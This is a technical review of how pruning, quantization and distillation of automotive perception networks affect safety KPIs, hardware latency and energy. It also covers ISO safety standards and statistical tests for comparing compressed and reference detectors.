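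Eight runs can reveal a large loss but not a small one. A version that completes all eight without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. Seven stop violations in eight runs are strong evidence of a problem, but the FP16 results only rule out very frequent failures.

The study left the perception networks unchanged, so it doesn't show whether a pruned detector misses more pedestrians. Its value for perception is the method of driving with every intermediate version and applying limits set in advance.

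### Pruning a detector for the controller behind it

In *Controller-aware Perception Neural Network Pruning for CPS Safety Optimization*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2026) pruned the YOLOv8 detector and judged each version by its effect on a vehicle controller instead of by mAP. They calculated this effect with equations of motion, without running a vehicle or a driving simulator.

They trained the detector on KITTI and estimated the distance to each object from the width and height of its box. The perception error is

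ε = (1/N) · (Σ |Ẑ − Z| / Z + number of missed objects)

N is the number of real objects, Z is an object's true distance and Ẑ is the estimated distance. The sum covers the detected objects, and each miss counts as an error of 100%. Without this penalty, a detector could improve its score by missing objects whose distance is hard to estimate. The team also measured the time h that each version takes to process an image on an RTX 4090 graphics card, and designed the controller for that interval.

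Reachability analysis then computes every state the vehicle could enter. For example, suppose a controller removes half of the measured distance from the lane centre at each step. The car starts within 0.1 m of the centre, and the measurement can be wrong by up to 0.4 m. After one step, the car is at most 0.25 m from the centre, after two steps at most 0.325 m, and in the long run at most 0.4 m. It could therefore be anywhere in a band 0.8 m wide. For a vehicle with several quantities to track, the calculation is

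X[k+1] = Φ · X[k] ⊕ Γ · U[k]

X[k] is the set of possible states at step k, and U[k] is the set of possible commands. Φ and Γ describe how the vehicle moves during the interval h, and ⊕ adds every element of one set to every element of the other. The safety measure D is the largest distance between any two states in the same set. Xu, Hobbs and colleagues introduced this measure in 2024 in *GPU Partitioning & Neural Architecture Sizing for Safety-Driven Sensing in Autonomous Systems*.

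Pruning affects D through both perception error and processing speed. A larger error widens the sets, while faster processing lets the controller correct more often. The team calculated D in advance for a grid of about 50,000 combinations of ε and h. For each of ten pruning methods, they then fitted a scaling law, a curve D(p) that predicts D from the pruning ratio p. The software starts with a few ratios and adds new ones where the curve is steep or the samples are far apart. It then uses the finished curve to find the smallest network whose D stays below a chosen limit. The average prediction error was below 10% for every method.

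The calculations covered lane keeping by a one-tenth-scale race car and cruise control. With almost no pruning, the detector had about 68 million parameters.

| Controller | Limit on D | D with almost no pruning | Parameters after pruning | D after pruning | D with the nine other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 9 | 3.18 | 49.1 million | 8.54 | 490 to 258,083 |
| Cruise control | 49 | 8.82 | 45.3 million | 46.46 | 223 to 229 |

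Only network slimming, which removes channels with small scaling factors, met both limits. For lane keeping, removing 28% of the parameters almost tripled D. The very high D values for the other methods suggest that they had ruined the detector, and an ordinary mAP test would probably have rejected those versions too. The comparison therefore does not show that D leads to a better choice than mAP.

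Chen and colleagues report that searching with the scaling law is up to 148 times faster than trying all 400 pruning ratios. Binary search is a fairer comparison, and for lane keeping it took 2,683 seconds, against 841 with the scaling law. Fitting the curves took another 5,577 seconds, so the scaling law saves time overall only if at least four searches are run.

A bigger problem is that ε is an average, while reachability analysis is meant to cover the worst case. A detector that misses 6% of all objects and measures the rest perfectly has the same ε as one that finds every object with a distance error of 6%, even though a car using the first can hit a pedestrian it never detected. The team also excluded partly hidden objects, such as a child stepping out from behind a parked car. For lane keeping, they used the error in the distance to objects ahead as the error in the car's own state,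 though the two are largely unrelated.

The published values of D have no unit. If they are in metres, even 3.18 is far too large, since a 3.5 m lane scaled to one tenth is only 0.35 m wide. The limits can help compare pruned versions, but they do not show that the car would stay in its lane. To show that, a team would need the largest plausible error in each condition, with missed objects treated as a separate case.

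### Compressed perception in a driving simulator

Few published studies test compressed perception networks in driving. Irfan and colleagues note that work on compressed driving networks typically reports only detection scores and frame rates, and only for the final version of the network. The clearest exception is *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes a test of INT8 quantization on UniAD and VAD, two networks that combine perception, prediction and planning.

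The team used PTQ with 256 calibration frames to quantize the feature extractor, which processes the camera images, all the later modules, or both. They drove each version on 220 routes of about 150 m in CARLA, with lane changes, emergency braking and weather that included dense fog. While the network was computing, the simulated car kept following its last command. The driving score is the completed share of a route multiplied by penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

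| Parts in INT8 | UniAD, driving score | UniAD, frames per second | VAD, driving score | VAD, frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.92 | 22 | 34.46 | 58 |
| Feature extractor | 36.59 | 28 | 34.95 | 70 |
| Later modules | 29.53 | 25 | 29.83 | 67 |
| Whole network | 29.57 | 31 | 28.80 | 71 |

Quantizing the whole network lowered the driving score by 24% for UniAD and 16% for VAD, although both ran faster. Nearly all of the loss came from the later modules. The feature extractor contributed little or nothing, since its 2.3-point loss for UniAD is close to the random variation between runs. In a separate test of delay, UniAD scored 1.9 points lower at five frames per second than at three.

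Ji and colleagues recommend INT8 for the feature extractor and higher precision for planning. The advice on the feature extractor is well supported, but the advice on planning is less certain because they quantized the planner together with the other later modules, including object detection. If the loss came from detection, keeping only the planner in FP16 would not help. They report no collision rates for the quantized versions, so the share of the loss due to crashes is unknown.

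Ji's team also removed whole modules, and earlier results on recorded data again proved misleading. Removing motion prediction from VAD cut its driving score from 31.92 to 19.65, although ParaDrive, an earlier study on recorded data, had suggested that such modules could be separated from planning with little loss. Removing the module that predicts occupied space raised UniAD's score from 30.69 to 35.89. That module sometimes triggered a calculation that took more than 150 ms, typically when an obstacle was ahead and the car most needed to react quickly. Removing the segmentation module also raised UniAD's score slightly, but the car collided more often, mainly with fixed structures.

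*Orion-Lite* (2026) and *DSDrive* (2025) test distilled driving networks in CARLA, but both distil a language model's reasoning rather than a detector. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) has a driving test closer to the KPI for missed pedestrians. It runs a YOLOv8s detector in a simulated braking loop on 155 routes with three seeds each, and counts both missed braking and unnecessary hard braking. The tests vary how much of the camera image the detector processes but do not change the network. A team could run the reference model and each compressed version through the same loop and compare their counts after every compression step.

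## Measurements on vehicle computers

Engineers have to measure a compressed network's speed, memory use and energy use on the target hardware, because the effects of compression depend on the chip. Halving the number of weights does not always make a network faster, and using fewer bits per weight can make it slower.

### Calculation and memory traffic

A chip needs time to calculate and time to move data to and from memory. It can do both at once, so the slower of the two sets the shortest possible time for a layer:

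time ≥ max(operations / operations per second, bytes moved / bytes per second)

Engineers call this the roofline model. The Orin chip, for example, can perform at most 254 trillion INT8 operations and move at most 200 GB of data per second. A layer of 3 × 3 filters that turns 64 feature maps of 1920 × 1080 values into 64 new ones needs about 153 billion operations and moves about 265 MB.

| Version of the layer | Calculation | Data transfer | Shortest possible time |
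|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 ms | 1.3 ms | 1.3 ms |
| Half the weights zero, chip cannot skip zeros | 0.6 ms | 1.3 ms | 1.3 ms |
| Half the weights zero, chip skips them all | 0.3 ms | 1.3 ms | 1.3 ms |
| Half the filters removed in this layer and the one before | 0.15 ms | 0.7 ms | 0.7 ms |

Setting weights to zero leaves all the feature maps in place, so the chip moves as much data as before. Removing filters reduces the data moved because it eliminates whole maps. Software can also reduce transfers by keeping part of the maps in the chip's small internal memory. Calculation time then matters more, but zeros still save time only if the chip can skip them.

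### Why zeros rarely save time

Graphics chips multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, and multiplying by zero takes as long as any other multiplication. Software can leave out the zero weights when storing a layer, but then it has to record the positions of the others. In *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks*, Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues (2021) estimate that the position of an 8-bit weight takes 16 bits or more even in layers of modest size. If pruning removes half the weights and each position takes 16 bits, each remaining weight needs 24 bits instead of 8, and the pruned layer takes 50% more memory than the original.

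Mishra and colleagues at NVIDIA cite tests in which removing 95% of individual weights barely sped the network up or even slowed it down. Removing 87.5% cuts the number of operations to an eighth, but the small vision networks in *The Sparsity Roofline* (2023) kept their accuracy only up to a speedup of about 1.5×. On the Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA board, the specially written code in *Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Sparse Convolution* (2026) ran 1.19 times as fast as ordinary code at 91% sparsity and 1.52 times as fast at 98%.

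Wang (2020), in *SparseRT*, achieved larger speedups by generating special GPU code for sparse layers. The speedups averaged 3.4× at 90% sparsity and 5.4× at 95% for two common types of layer. But in the tests by Liebenwein and colleagues, ResNet-20 and ResNet-18 could lose only about two thirds of their weights, on average, before accuracy on corrupted images fell too far. A team that prunes individual weights for speed may therefore have to go well past that limit.

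Newer NVIDIA chips can skip zeros in a regular pattern called 2:4 sparsity, in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Each remaining weight needs two extra bits to record its position, so the pattern saves about 38% of the memory for INT8 weights. It also doubles the peak calculation rate, but only large layers come close to that gain.

Orin's separate deep learning accelerator (DLA) supports the same pattern for INT8 convolutions with more than 64 output channels, according to *Achieving Near-Zero-Overhead Multi-Model Hierarchical Classification in Real-Time Detection Pipelines* (2026). The expected throughput is about twice as high, but the paper lists the test as future work. Teams that combine this pattern with channel pruning could lose DLA support for some layers, because a layer cut from 96 channels to 48 would no longer qualify.

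Removing whole filters speeds up networks on ordinary hardware. In *Multi-Task Network Pruning and Embedded Optimization for Real-time Deployment in ADAS*, Dellinger, Mendoza Barrenechea and colleagues (2021) describe an early example from the supplier Valeo, a network that processed images from four fisheye cameras on a low-power car chip. Filter pruning reduced the computation from 6.0 to 3.5 billion operations, a factor of 1.7, and the frame rate rose by almost the same factor, from 8 to 14 frames per second.

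### When fewer bits are slower

INT8 speeds up calculation only if the chip has suitable instructions. *Is INT8 Portable?* (Shin, September 2026), a study from the Korea Automotive Technology Institute, timed the classifier ResNet-50 on four processors. All four ran the same model file with the same software library, though the library versions differed.

| Processor | FP32 | INT8 | Effect of INT8 |
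|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex-A78AE (Jetson AGX Orin) | 38.5 ms | 18.2 ms | 2.11× faster |
| Cortex-A76 (Raspberry Pi 5) | 145.0 ms | 79.1 ms | 1.83× faster |
| Cortex-A53 (i.MX8M Nano) | 680.2 ms | 1,123.0 ms | 1.65× slower |
| Intel Core i9-10900K | 9.3 ms | 16.3 ms | 1.76× slower |

The two processors that gained have an instruction that multiplies several pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds up the products in one step. The other two lack it, so they have to convert the numbers to a wider format first, and this extra work outweighs the savings.

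The accelerator on Valeo's chip works only with 16-bit numbers, so 8-bit storage could not speed up its calculations. Dellinger and colleagues still stored the largest feature maps in 8 bits to reduce memory traffic, and the accelerator converted them back to 16 bits.

Orin's DLA has the opposite limitation. It is designed for INT8, and Shin found it almost 14 times slower in FP16. It processed about 1.55 times as many images per joule as Orin's GPU when running convolutional networks. But it doesn't support many of the operations in transformers, so the software split the transformer detector DETR into 326 layers for the DLA and 404 for the GPU. Split this way, the network took 399 ms per image in FP16, compared with 13 ms on the GPU alone.

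### The same INT8 network on different chips

Shin mainly investigated whether an INT8 network behaves the same on every chip. The study covered the four processors above, a workstation graphics card, Orin's GPU and DLA, and two neural processing units (NPUs), Qualcomm's Hexagon and DEEPX's DX-M1. It used the classifiers ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 and the detectors DETR, YOLO26n and YOLOv5s. Two 3D detectors, BEVFormer and BEVDet, were only timed because Shin had no trained weights for them.

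In the central test, Shin ran ResNet-50 with identical quantization scales on pairs of devices and counted how many of 1,000 images received the same label on both devices.

| Devices | Same label in FP32 | Same label in INT8 |
|---|---|---|
| Orin CPU and Raspberry Pi 5 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| i.MX8M Nano and Raspberry Pi 5 | 1,000 | 965 |
| i.MX8M Nano and Core i9 | 1,000 | 961 |
| Raspberry Pi 5 and Core i9 | 1,000 | 958 |
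| Orin GPU and Orin CPU | 1,000 | 961 |

Only the devices in the first pair share a routine for integer calculations. All the routines compute the same sums, since integer addition is exact, but they differ slightly in how they scale each 32-bit sum back to 8 bits and round it. If one routine gets 41.49 and another gets 41.51, the stored activations differ by a full quantization step. Later layers can enlarge that difference until the label changes.

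Overall accuracy barely reflects how often processors disagree. INT8 ResNet-50 scored 76.2% on Orin's GPU and 75.0% on its CPU, but the two gave different labels to 39 images. Shin also tried limiting all scales to powers of two, which had made two GPU routines agree in a language model. In this test, this restriction reduced agreement between the Raspberry Pi and the Core i9 from 958 images to 919 or 869, depending on how the scales were rounded.

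Some cars run perception on two different chips and compare the results to catch faults. Shin argues that INT8 undermines such checks. The concern is reasonable, but the 4% disagreement found with ResNet-50 may overstate how often two pedestrian detectors would disagree. ResNet-50 chooses among 1,000 classes, including many similar dog breeds, so a tiny rounding difference can easily change the label. But fog shrinks the margins between scores, so two chips might disagree most often when visibility is poor, which the study does not test.

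Both NPUs need their manufacturer's own quantization software. When Shin supplied an already quantized ResNet-50, Qualcomm's software discarded the scales without warning. The network compiled and ran, but its accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%. Quantizing the network with Qualcomm's software instead gave 73.5%. DEEPX's software stopped with an error when given the already quantized network, which is safer. Its own quantization gave 76.6%.

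DETR lost much more accuracy than ResNet-50. INT8 quantization lowered DETR's mAP from 42.1 to 24.0 on the workstation card and from 42.4 to 23.8 on Orin. For small objects, mAP fell by 77 to 85%, which is a concern for detecting distant pedestrians. DEEPX's software avoided the loss by leaving most of the transformer in FP32 on an ordinary processor, but each image then took just over a second to process.

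Even when two tools quantized roughly the same part of DETR, the results differed. With INT8 only in the convolutional layers that extract features, mAP fell by 37% with one tool and not at all with DEEPX's. Shin attributes the difference to calibration. The first tool set each activation range by the largest value observed, while DEEPX's used a moving average that dampens outliers. This explanation is consistent with how outliers affect rounding, but Shin inferred it by ruling out others and did not test it by swapping the calibration methods.

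Shin tested only one unit of each device and measured most latencies once. Differences of a few percent are therefore unreliable, but chance cannot plausibly explain a slowdown of 1.7× or an accuracy of 0.5%.

### Why KPIs from a workstation may not hold in the car

Teams often test quantization on a workstation by simulating the rounding in floating-point software. In Shin's simulation, SmoothQuant, a method that reduces outliers in the activations, recovered 60% of the mAP that DETR had lost to quantization. On Orin, it recovered only about 9%, because the deployment software quantized just one type of layer.

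That software was TensorRT, NVIDIA's tool for preparing networks for its chips. Engineers typically export the trained network to ONNX, a common file format. TensorRT then merges layers, chooses a number format for each and times several routines on the chip to find the fastest. A version for Orin may therefore use different integer routines from a version for a workstation card, and the two may label the same input differently. TensorRT can also speed up an uncompressed network, so a team should run the reference model and the compressed network in the same software before attributing a speedup to compression.

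Image preprocessing and software setup also affect accuracy and speed. In Shin's tests, resizing and cropping images differently changed accuracy by 1.07 points, about nine times the effect of quantization. In another case, a missing library file made the software run the network on the CPU without an error message, so it took 11.8 ms instead of 0.4 ms.

Data transfer can also dominate latency. On the DX-M1, YOLOv5s needed slightly less calculation time than ResNet-50 but processed only 41 images per second, compared with 1,079 for ResNet-50. YOLOv5s outputs 5.48 MB per image, compared with 4 KB for ResNet-50, and all of it has to cross a slow connection to the main processor. Pruning that leaves the output size unchanged would therefore hardly speed it up.

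A pedestrian miss rate measured on a workstation is therefore only an estimate of the miss rate in the car. To check it, a team has to run the same camera images through the final software on the target chip and compare the detections with those of the reference model. The test set must also be large enough. When Shin used 1,000 ImageNet images instead of all 50,000, measured accuracy was almost 10 points too high on average, and three measured effects of quantization changed sign.

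### MLPerf Automotive

The MLPerf Automotive benchmark gives buyers a standard way to compare car computers on three tasks. Its working group, which includes Shojaei and colleagues, intends carmakers to use it when they request quotations from suppliers.

| Task | Network | Input | Required share of FP32 accuracy | Fixed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D object detection | SSD | One synthetic image, 3840 × 2160 | 99.9% | 15 per second |
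| Segmentation | DeepLabv3+ | One synthetic image, 3840 × 2160 | 99.9% | 15 per second |
| 3D object detection | BEVFormer-tiny | Six real images, 800 × 450 | 99% | 12 per second |

In one test, the computer receives each input as soon as it finishes the last. In the other, inputs arrive at a fixed rate, as from a camera. Both tests report the 99.9th percentile of latency. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, the official results page, specifies 100,000 inputs for the fixed-rate test but lists only 128 images for SSD and DeepLabv3+ and 256 samples for BEVFormer-tiny. The inputs therefore repeat many times, and the set may not include a rare crowded scene that slows the computer.

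The benchmark's main division allows PTQ but not retraining, except for QAT when every participant can use the same retrained network. Shojaei and colleagues expect carmakers to retrain quantized networks before deployment, so the benchmark's INT8 networks may differ from those in real cars.

Two organizations submitted nine results in the first round, version 0.5, in July 2025. Seven used the FP32 reference networks and two used a vendor's optimized versions. Only one result came from the fixed-rate test. The hardware included a car computer and development servers, but nobody entered a system that met the functional safety requirements for production vehicles. In June 2026, MLCommons still listed this round as the latest.

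The accuracy limits are strict but cover only overall scores. The SSD reference network has an mAP of 71.41, so a quantized version may lose at most 0.07 points. The synthetic images include different weather and lighting, but the benchmark sets no separate limits for them. It also has no tests for calibration, adversarial attacks or memory faults.

Shojaei and colleagues plan to add power measurements and scores for difficult and rare objects. They also acknowledge that a compressed network may lose little accuracy on synthetic images but more on real ones.

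### Accuracy, latency, memory and energy

*UPAQ*, by Balasubramaniam, Sunny and Pasricha, reports the most complete measurements for 3D detectors. Their method keeps two or three of the nine weights in each 3 × 3 block, arranged in a row, column or diagonal, and stores them with 4 to 16 bits. They tested it on the lidar detector PointPillars and the camera detector SMOKE. The team's earlier method, *R-TOSS* (2023), uses similar pruning without quantization. The table also includes the Valeo network, with latency calculated from its frame rate. The Valeo memory figures show the space used while running, whereas the other figures in that column compare model sizes.

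| Network and version | Hardware | mAP | Latency | Memory | Energy per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars, original | Jetson Orin Nano | 79.0 | 36.0 ms | Reference | 0.86 J |
| PointPillars, INT8 PTQ | Jetson Orin Nano | 78.9 | 29.7 ms | 3.3× smaller | 0.71 J |
| PointPillars, *R-TOSS* | Jetson Orin Nano | 85.3 | 35.9 ms | 4.1× smaller | 0.86 J |
| PointPillars, *UPAQ* | Jetson Orin Nano | 84.3 | 18.2 ms | 5.6× smaller | 0.42 J |
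| SMOKE, original | Jetson Orin Nano | 29.9 | 127.5 ms | Reference | Reference |
| SMOKE, *UPAQ* | Jetson Orin Nano | 35.5 | 68.5 ms | 5.1× smaller | 47% less |
| YOLOv5s, original | Jetson TX2 | Not given | 742 ms | Reference | Reference |
| YOLOv5s, *R-TOSS* | Jetson TX2 | 76.4 | 345 ms | 4.4× smaller | 57% less |
| Valeo network, original | Low-power car chip | 70.5 | 125 ms for four images | 30 MB | Not given |
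| Valeo network, pruned | Low-power car chip | 68.2 | 71 ms for four images | 15 MB | Not given |
| Valeo network, pruned, 8 and 16 bits | Low-power car chip | 67.8 | 95 ms for four images | 13.2 MB | Not given |

Model size predicts speed poorly in the two *R-TOSS* rows. The method made YOLOv5s 4.4 times smaller and more than twice as fast on the older Jetson TX2, but PointPillars ran no faster on the Orin Nano after becoming 4.1 times smaller. *R-TOSS* (Balasubramaniam, Sunny and Pasricha, 2023) used a workstation card to test how different pruning patterns affect accuracy, so the 76.4 mAP and the 345 ms may come from different hardware. Even the shorter latency would take almost all of the 350 ms that Sony Honda allows from shutter to planner.

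Workstation tests can also exaggerate a speedup. *UPAQ* made PointPillars 3.4 times faster on an RTX 4080 but only twice as fast on the Orin Nano. The paper gives a single mAP for both devices, so it does not show whether accuracy differed between them.

The compressed PointPillars network saves energy almost entirely by finishing sooner, since the board drew about the same power while running either version. At ten lidar scans per second, it would save about 4.5 W. The SMOKE row gives only a percentage because the published figures imply a power draw of about 200 W, far too much for such a small board.

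In *UPAQ*, compression raised mAP by 5 points for PointPillars and by almost 6 for SMOKE. Additional training could explain these gains, as it may explain those in some of the classifier tests.

In Valeo's measurements, the pruned network reached 14 frames per second but moved 1.2 GB of data per second, while other software on the chip left room for only 1 GB per second. To reduce this traffic, Dellinger and colleagues kept more data in the chip's internal memory, which slowed the network to 10 frames per second. They then stored some feature maps in 8 bits, which brought the network to 10.5 frames per second and 0.96 GB per second, within all the limits.

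A network of the same size trained from scratch scored 65.2 mAP, compared with 68.2 for the pruned network. This suggests that pruning a large network is better than training a small one, although the pruned network had received much more training. The choice of ranking metric also mattered. Pruning by channel scaling factors at first affected object detection and segmentation about as much as pruning by filter norm, but it badly damaged the detection of dirt and water on the lens, so a car using that version might fail to detect that its camera is partly obstructed.

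## Safety standards and checking KPIs at every compression step

Car safety standards rarely mention compression, but several of their rules apply to it. The clearest advice on testing between compression steps comes from a 2019 industry paper.

### Advice from eleven companies

*Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel and colleagues, 2019) describes how carmakers and suppliers can develop safe automated vehicles. It was written by employees of eleven companies, including BMW, Volkswagen, Intel and Baidu. An appendix on neural networks divides development into four stages: define, specify, develop and evaluate, and deploy and monitor.

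At the define stage, a team chooses its KPIs and target hardware together. The suggested KPIs include performance by class, robustness to disturbances and attacks, and latency. The team also sets the required detection rate, the operational design domain (ODD) and memory limits. Lanyi and Syguda (2019), at the supplier Continental, likewise place KPIs and target hardware at this stage. If a team waits until it has seen the compression results to set its limits, it may choose ones that its fastest version already meets.

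Wood and colleagues discuss compression at the third stage, describing it as a cycle of compression steps and short fine-tuning phases that can use quantization, pruning and distillation. They warn that the level of quantization and the ranking metric for pruning considerably affect robustness, so they call tracking safety KPIs "highly relevant". They cite no experiment for the warning, but many of the later tests on classifiers and detectors support it. They also want teams to record the chosen compression methods, parameters and baselines as evidence for the safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough.

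Their advice on conflicts between the KPIs and the hardware limits is weaker. They ask for a balance that meets both, but do not explain what a team should do if no version of the network does. They also present the appendix as guidance, so teams are not required to follow it.

### What ISO requires

The slides *Safety for Automated Driving* (2019) describe a September 2019 application to ISO to turn the paper into a technical report. ISO published it as TR 4804 in 2020, with guidance on neural networks in Annex B. In April 2025, ISO replaced TR 4804 with TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025). The new document covers Level 3 systems, which let the driver look away but may prompt them to take over, and Level 4 systems, which need no human fallback. ISO revised the material on AI safety for this edition, so the 2019 advice on compression may no longer apply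 exactly as written.

ISO's PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), sets out the general rules for AI in cars. It covers safety-related AI in series-production vehicles but leaves out the details of particular methods, such as deep neural networks. Annex B of TS 5083 applies PAS 8800 to automated driving.

A draft of PAS 8800 that ISO circulated in August 2024 includes an annex with a part on the "target execution environment". This part has sections on optimizing parameters and architecture, on distillation, and on analysing differences. Quantization and pruning would fit under optimization. The annex is informative, so it offers advice and sets no requirements.

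The binding rules affect compression indirectly. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) restates many of them for the British standards body BSI. Teams must identify differences between the development and target environments and assess how these could affect the safety requirements. Moving a network from FP32 on a workstation to INT8 on a car chip creates such a difference. Teams must also test AI components both alone and as part of the integrated system, with pass and fail criteria for every test.

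PAS 8800 requires re-approval of any modified AI system before it returns to operation, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026). A manufacturer that sends a smaller network to cars already on the road would therefore have to approve the system again.

None of these rules clearly requires a test after every intermediate step. A team could probably compress a network ten times, test only the last version thoroughly and still comply. The reasons for testing in between come from the 2019 advice and from experiments such as the Duckietown driving study, in which INT8 conversion undid part of what distillation had restored.

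The rules may change soon. ISO listed TS 5083 for revision in December 2025 and PAS 8800 in February 2026. Work on DIN's report *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* began in June 2026. ISO is also drafting a more general document, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on lightweight AI systems*. A proposal for lightweight AI guidelines, published by BSI, warns that shrinking a model can make it underperform. Guidance for all industries is unlikely to set limits for missed pedestrians, so car teams will still have to derive their own.

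### A stop-sign detector that skips compression

Hawkins applies PAS 8800 to a network that detects traffic signs. The example has three main safety limits:

- The network must detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 m.
- It must not report, with more than 99% confidence in any frame, a stop sign that does not exist.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 m of its true position.

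If the team averages over all signs, a detector that misses one sign in twenty in every frame still meets the first limit. Missing only two frames of a sign would be harmless, because a car at 40 mph takes about 4.5 seconds to cover 80 m, which gives the detector 45 frames at ten per second. Compression could turn these scattered misses into complete ones without changing the KPI. A second limit, on signs missed in many consecutive frames, would catch this.

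Hawkins then combines the three limits into one requirement, an mAP of at least 0.90, which must hold across set levels of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage to the sign. He notes that the team must justify why this mAP satisfies the original limits. Compression can invalidate that justification. For example, a quantized network might place signs less accurately but rank its detections slightly better, leaving mAP unchanged. The team should therefore check the original limits directly for every compressed version.

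The fog test would be useful for comparing versions of the detector. The chosen detector keeps an mAP of 0.90 until artificial haze reaches a strength of 0.5. If a compressed version fell below 0.90 at a strength of 0.4, the team would know how much haze tolerance that version had lost.

The example does not cover compression. It also excludes random hardware failures and systematic faults in the execution platform, on the assumption that the manufacturer deals with them elsewhere. If a conversion tool silently discards quantization scales, as one did in the Korean portability tests, the error could therefore go unnoticed unless another team checks for it.

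### From vehicle risk to a KPI limit

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) argues that PAS 8800 starts too late, because it assumes that someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into KPIs and error rates for the AI component. ISO places hazard and risk analysis outside PAS 8800 and refers to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for it, but Werling and colleagues find ISO 21448 vague about how to do the conversion at Level 3 and above.

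Their framework comes from BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They consider the problem smaller at Level 2, where the driver supervises. There, a team can set a limit for the whole vehicle, such as one lane-keeping failure per 1,000 hours, and check it in road tests.

Comparing a compressed model with its reference model cannot replace a limit based on risk. If the reference model misses too many pedestrians, a compressed version whose miss rate is only 0.1 percentage points higher is also unsafe.

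Werling and colleagues illustrate the conversion with a car that brakes when at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Allowing for the small counts, they estimate the miss probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ as 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the misses are independent, the chance that the car fails to brake is

p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

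A team can also use the same formula in reverse to set a KPI limit for the compressed network. Suppose the third sensor is a camera, and the car may fail to brake in at most 0.000015 of encounters. If the other two sensors are unchanged, the camera's miss probability can rise from 0.30% to about 0.43%, which is the KPI limit for compressing its network. If compression doubles the miss probability to 0.60%, the chance of failing to brake rises to about 0.00002, above the allowed 0.000015.

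The predicted failure rate depends heavily on the assumption that the sensors miss pedestrians independently. If the one pedestrian missed by the second sensor were also one of the two missed by the third, the car would have failed to brake once in 1,000 encounters, about 90 times as often as the formula predicts. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first analysis and treat dependence separately. Fog can affect both camera and lidar, so a team that compresses both networks should count the pedestrians that both miss.

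Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm offer example limits for a network that checks whether the car is still within its ODD. Its accuracy must be at least 99% by day and night, fall by less than 1% in light to moderate rain or fog, and differ by no more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural roads. The last limit would reveal a compression step that reduces accuracy on only one type of road, but the team also needs the 99% limit to detect a step that reduces accuracy equally on all of them.

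They also allow at most one false classification in ten hours. A network that makes five classifications per second makes 180,000 in ten hours, so the 99% limit would allow 1,800 errors, while this limit would allow one. The two limits are consistent only if the second counts longer episodes instead of single outputs. Teams should define what counts as one error before compressing, because the definition can determine whether a version passes.

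### A procedure for each step

A team can combine the advice and requirements above into one procedure:

1. Fix the KPIs, the test conditions and the target hardware before compressing. Give each KPI an absolute limit and a maximum loss relative to the reference model.
2. Set aside a final test set that the developers never see, and use other data for training and for checks between steps.
3. Measure every KPI for the reference model.
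4. Apply one compression step and test the network. Then fine-tune it and test it again.
5. Compare both results with the reference model.
6. Run the fine-tuned version on the target hardware, with the software intended for the car, and repeat the comparison.
7. If it breaks a KPI limit, go back to the last version that passed and change the step.
8. Run the final test set on the version intended for release.

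Testing before and after fine-tuning helps locate the cause of a problem. If pruning raises the miss rate at night and fine-tuning does not bring it back down, the team may need to prune less or add night images to the training data. If the miss rate rises only after fine-tuning, the training data or settings are the more likely cause. The first test is for diagnosis, since a version that fails it can still pass after fine-tuning.

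The team can go back a step only if it has kept everything that produced the earlier version, including the weights, the calibration images, the quantization scales, the random seeds and the versions of the conversion software. Wood and colleagues list most of these items as safety evidence.

The final test set has to remain unseen because choosing among many versions favours lucky results. Suppose a team tests 20 versions on 1,000 pedestrians each, and every version has a true miss rate of 5%. If the random errors are independent, the best version will show a miss rate of about 3.7% on average. With a limit of 4%, the team would probably approve a version whose true miss rate is too high. Testing all versions on the same pedestrians makes the errors less independent, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

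Calibration images for PTQ also count as development data, because they influence the finished network. Hawkins goes further and has people outside the development team create the verification data. If a version fails the final test and the developers use the test images to repair it, the team needs a new final test set.

### Comparing the same pedestrians

Suppose the reference network misses 500 of 10,000 test pedestrians and the compressed network misses 530. If each network had been tested on different pedestrians, the difference could easily be due to chance. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if compression had no effect, would be about 0.34. But both networks processed the same images, so the team can compare their results for each pedestrian.

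| | Compressed network detects | Compressed network misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model detects | 9,410 | 90 |
| Reference model misses | 60 | 440 |

McNemar's test uses only the 150 pedestrians on whom the networks disagree. If compression did no net harm, each of them would be equally likely to be newly missed or regained. With b newly missed and c regained pedestrians, the test statistic is

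χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (90 − 60)² / (90 + 60) = 6.0

The p-value is now about 0.014, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Each person should count only once, however many frames they appear in.

Suppose 400 of the pedestrians appear at night. The compressed network misses 12 that the original network detected and detects 4 that the original missed. With so few disagreements, an exact calculation is more reliable than the formula. The probability that 16 tosses of a fair coin split at least as unevenly as 12 to 4 is about 0.08. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the team has not shown that compression does harm at night.

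These results do not show whether compression is safe at night. The miss rate for night pedestrians rose by 2 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points for all pedestrians. A rough 95% interval for the increase at night runs from about zero to 4 points. If the KPI allows an increase of 1 point, the network could be well within the limit or far outside it. There are too few night pedestrians to tell, so the team needs more night images. With 1,600 night pedestrians and the same proportions, the interval would narrow to between about 1 and 3 points, which would be good evidence that the network exceeds the limit.

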